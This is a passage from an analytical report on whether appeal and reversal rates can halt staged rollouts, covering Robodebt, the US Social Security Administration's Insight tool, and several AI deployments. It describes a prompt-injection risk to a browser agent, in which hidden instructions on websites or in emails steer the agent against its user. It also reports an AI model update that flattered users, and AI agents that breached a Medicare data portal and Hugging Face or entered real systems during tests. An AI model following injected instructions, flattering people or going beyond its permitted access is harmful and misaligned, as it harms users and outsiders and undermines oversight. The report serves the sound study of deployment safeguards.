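The pilot also differed from the system the department later launched. Staff in the pilot went through the figures with people by phone, while the online version required people to enter their own income. Until January 2017, the first letter did not include a phone number for help. Glenn also points out that 100,000 cases handled by staff in 2015–16 were generally higher-risk than the ones that followed, so the full rollout may have included more people who owed nothing.

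The online system began with a limited release of about 1,000 cases in July 2016, and the full rollout started in September. People had 21 days to answer the first letter, so few could have received a debt, appealed and had a decision before the full rollout. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* reports that the department was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. The department expected to review 783,000 cases in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year under the old manual process.

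### Why 431 tribunal decisions didn't stop Robodebt

Complaints to the department stayed below 1% of the letters it sent. But the department did not count it as a complaint when someone phoned about a debt and staff recalculated it. One woman asked for several reviews and handed in her payslips, and staff cut her debt from $2,203 to $332, but the department had no record of a formal complaint from her. The number of people who contacted the Ombudsman about Centrelink, the department's welfare service, rose by 87% between July 2016 and January 2017.

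Journalists reported that the system had an error rate of 20%. Glenn disputed this, because the 20% were people who received a letter, explained the mismatch and were never charged. He was right that this figure didn't measure wrong debts, but the department had no better one, because it had not estimated how many debts were too high or too low. He suggested testing a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied, which would have been close to a random audit. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, but this was not very reassuring because the department often lacked the most important information.

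In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that using averaged income to raise debts was unlawful. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, a later royal commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings or similar later ones. Decisions at the first level were private, and an appeal would have made them public. The department recalculated individual debts and kept using averaging for everyone else.

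AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that the scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019. The 431 decisions amount to about one for every 900 people. The department may have made many other corrections that this count omits, but the tribunal's decisions alone would never have triggered a percentage limit. Yet Carney's reasoning applied to every debt that relied on averaging. A gate should therefore have a second stop rule based on the reason for a reversal. If a reviewer finds a fault that could affect other people, the operator should have to check their cases before expanding.

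The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that the government set up a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and that the new tribunal publish them. But warnings had already reached officials. A 2018 article by Carney and another tribunal decision prompted the social services department to seek legal advice, and the draft it received that August concluded that averaging was not permissible. The department neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

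Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time, whereas the tribunal could decide only individual cases and the Ombudsman could only make recommendations. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The court's ruling in that legal challenge did not depend on the reversal rate having passed a limit.

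### Social Security's Insight software

The US Social Security Administration had unusually good reversal data but apparently didn't use it to decide when to expand the use of a new tool called Insight. The software checks draft decisions on disability benefits for about 30 possible problems, such as citing a rule for the wrong age group, but doesn't decide who gets benefits. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is partly an insider's account of Insight's history, since Kurt Glaze created the software.

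In early 2017 the agency let some of its appeals staff try Insight voluntarily. It found that the software did not slow them down, and most of those who answered a survey said its feedback was accurate and easy to interpret. The agency made Insight available to all adjudicative staff at the appeals level in late 2017 and at the hearings level a year later. Internal studies have linked Insight to better work, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands have been limited.

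The appeals office already recorded why courts sent cases back, and used the reasons to train staff and clarify confusing policies. It could have given Insight to randomly chosen staff and compared their later remands with those of other staff. But because most claimants waited over a year for an appeal, the results would not have arrived before the first expansion. The agency's lighter test was probably reasonable for software that only suggests problems for a person to check. However, the volunteers may have been unusually keen on the software, and a survey can't show whether they stopped looking for errors the software didn't flag.

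Another Social Security model predicted which pending cases would end in an award, so that staff could handle them sooner. It selected about 10% of cases, although judges normally awarded full benefits in only 2.5–3%. If those rates applied to the same cases, at least seven in ten of its predictions were wrong. The agency limited the damage by hiding the predictions from the people who decided the cases. Some claimants may have waited longer because the model put others ahead of them, but they received no contestable decision about their place in the queue.

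### Canary releases and the flattering update

AI companies adopted staged rollouts from software engineering. In a canary release, which extends the canary tests described earlier, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of its users, then to 5% and 25%, and withdraws it, often automatically, if crashes, delays or other measurements get worse. This works well when restoring the old version undoes most of the harm, which isn't true of a wrongly stopped housing payment.

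In April 2025, after a small test with users, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it launched the update based on the evaluations and the user test.

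OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April, after monitoring early use and feedback. The small test had missed the problem because people generally don't object to being flattered, just as benefit recipients don't appeal against overpayments. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, which it thought had contributed to the problem. It had therefore used users' approval both to train the model and to help judge whether it was ready.

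Complaints after the full release helped reveal the fault. They worked better here than in Robodebt because millions of people could see the behaviour and OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when user tests looked good. That policy would have given the expert testers' doubts more influence, though OpenAI still decides whether such doubts are serious enough to block a launch.

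### Anthropic's browser pilot

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying subscribers an agent that could click, type and fill in forms in their web browsers. The main risk was that a malicious website or email could contain hidden instructions that the agent would follow instead of the user's. Anthropic tested this with 123 staged cases and reported in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) that the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new protections and 11.2% with them.

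Anthropic wanted to bring these rates much closer to zero before a wider release, but it didn't publish a limit. In November, it reported that a newer model had reduced the success rate to about 1% in a different set of tests, and it opened the agent to all subscribers on its most expensive individual plan. Other paying subscribers got access in December. Anthropic also collected feedback from pilot users but has not published any rate of complaints or rejected actions that would have stopped the expansion.

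Staged attacks were a better test than complaints for this risk. A user might never notice that an agent had forwarded an email to a stranger, and with only 1,000 users there might have been no real attacks. But the attack rate covers only the attacks the testers thought of. It also doesn't measure how often the agent harms someone through an ordinary mistake.

### Account bans and age checks

Account bans are the closest thing AI companies have to the decisions in the housing pilot. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's contest rate was 3.5% and its reversal share was 10.6%. Comparable figures from other AI developers are hard to find. Anthropic does not appear to have named a reversal rate at which it would slow its bans. The contest rate may be low partly because someone who loses a free account, unlike a benefit recipient, can switch to a competitor or open a new account, even if the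 company's rules forbid one.

Age checks are similar, except that the person can often correct a mistake without waiting for an appeal. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT users were under 18 and giving them a more restricted version. An adult wrongly placed in that version can regain full access by taking a selfie for an identity-checking company. YouTube also lets misclassified adults prove their age. Neither company appears to have published how many adults do this.

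If they did, the number would be a minimum count of misclassified adults, as long as the identity check was accurate. It would leave out adults who never noticed the restrictions or didn't want to hand over a selfie. It would also leave out every child the system took for an adult, since a child has little reason to complain about having more freedom. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. A company has to estimate that figure by testing the system on people whose ages it knows, because adults' objections don't measure it.

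### What counts as a contest when an agent acts?

An AI agent that edits files or books travel doesn't issue formal decisions that people can appeal. Its operator can count how often people interrupt it, refuse an action it proposes, or complain afterwards, but these are all weaker signals than an appeal.

| Signal | Why it can occur without a mistake | Why a mistake can go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
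| User interrupts the agent | She changes her mind | She isn't watching |
| User rejects a proposed action | She prefers another way to do it | She approves everything out of habit |
| User complains afterwards | She dislikes the cost or the delay | She never learns what the agent did |

An appeal also has a reviewer who decides whether the objection was right. Nobody usually checks whether an interruption was justified.

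Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how difficult these signals are to interpret. New users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had probably learned to let the agent work and step in when something looked wrong. A company that counted interruptions as errors would therefore see its agent's error rate rise as users became better at supervising it.

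Interruptions can still be useful in a canary release. If a company randomly assigned similar users to two versions and users interrupted the new one twice as often, the company would have good reason to pause the release and review some of the sessions. It should also review sessions without interruptions, for the same reason that the city should audit housing payments nobody contested.

### People outside the pilot

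All of these signals come from the person using the agent, but an agent can also harm people who have never used it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

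Patients with records in such a system have no account with OpenAI and receive no decision from it, so they can't appeal. For three months, the government responsible for the portal couldn't complain either. The cleaner in the housing pilot, by contrast, got a letter. Outsiders can object only if the company promptly tells them what its agent has done.

Other agents got into outside systems while still being tested. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own.

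A pilot of 2,000 benefit recipients confines most of the possible harm to those recipients and the people close to them. A test of an agent with internet access doesn't confine harm to a known group, even if nobody outside the company is using the agent yet. The contest rate would be meaningless for such a test, because there are no contestable decisions to divide by. Before a company gives an agent more access, it needs evidence that the agent stays within its restrictions. That evidence needs to come from records of the agent's actions and from outside testers' attempts to make it break those restrictions.

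### What stopped these rollouts, and what didn't

| Case | Main evidence at the small stage | Role of contests or complaints | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Wrong flags by group; number and results of investigations | None reported | A city official ended it |
| Robodebt | Share of cases with a debt; average debt; appeal rate | Low appeal rate seemed reassuring; later tribunal losses did not change the method | Expanded, then ended after a court ruling |
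| Insight | Speed of casework; staff survey | None reported in the decision to expand | Expanded |
| GPT-4o update | Automated evaluations; users' preferences; expert testers' impressions | Feedback after full release revealed the fault | Reversed within days |
| Anthropic's browser agent | Success rate of staged attacks; user feedback | No complaint rate published | Expanded |

A contest or reversal rate from the small stage did not stop the expansion in any of these cases. The GPT-4o update comes closest, but OpenAI acted on informal feedback after releasing the update to everyone.

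Robodebt is the clearest case where officials had contest data and it didn't help. They found the pilot's low appeal rate reassuring and later ignored tribunal rulings that should have worried them. With Medicare's recovery audits, by contrast, Congress ordered the expansion before it had a full set of appeal figures.

Most of the remaining rollouts were judged on evidence other than appeals. Amsterdam checked the model's flags against investigators' findings, Utah relies on physicians' reviews, and CMS acted on missing letters and unfinished software in its AI prior authorization pilot. These checks could reveal a problem even if nobody appealed.

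But these cases are a biased sample, because journalists and official inquiries concentrate on failures, especially large ones. If a benefits office dropped a pilot after a dozen successful appeals, there would probably be no public record. Companies also reverse canary releases without announcing it. Harmful systems that draw few appeals are also missing if no audit reveals their mistakes. Robodebt shows that a low appeal rate can accompany a disastrous expansion, but we can't estimate from the published cases how often that happens.
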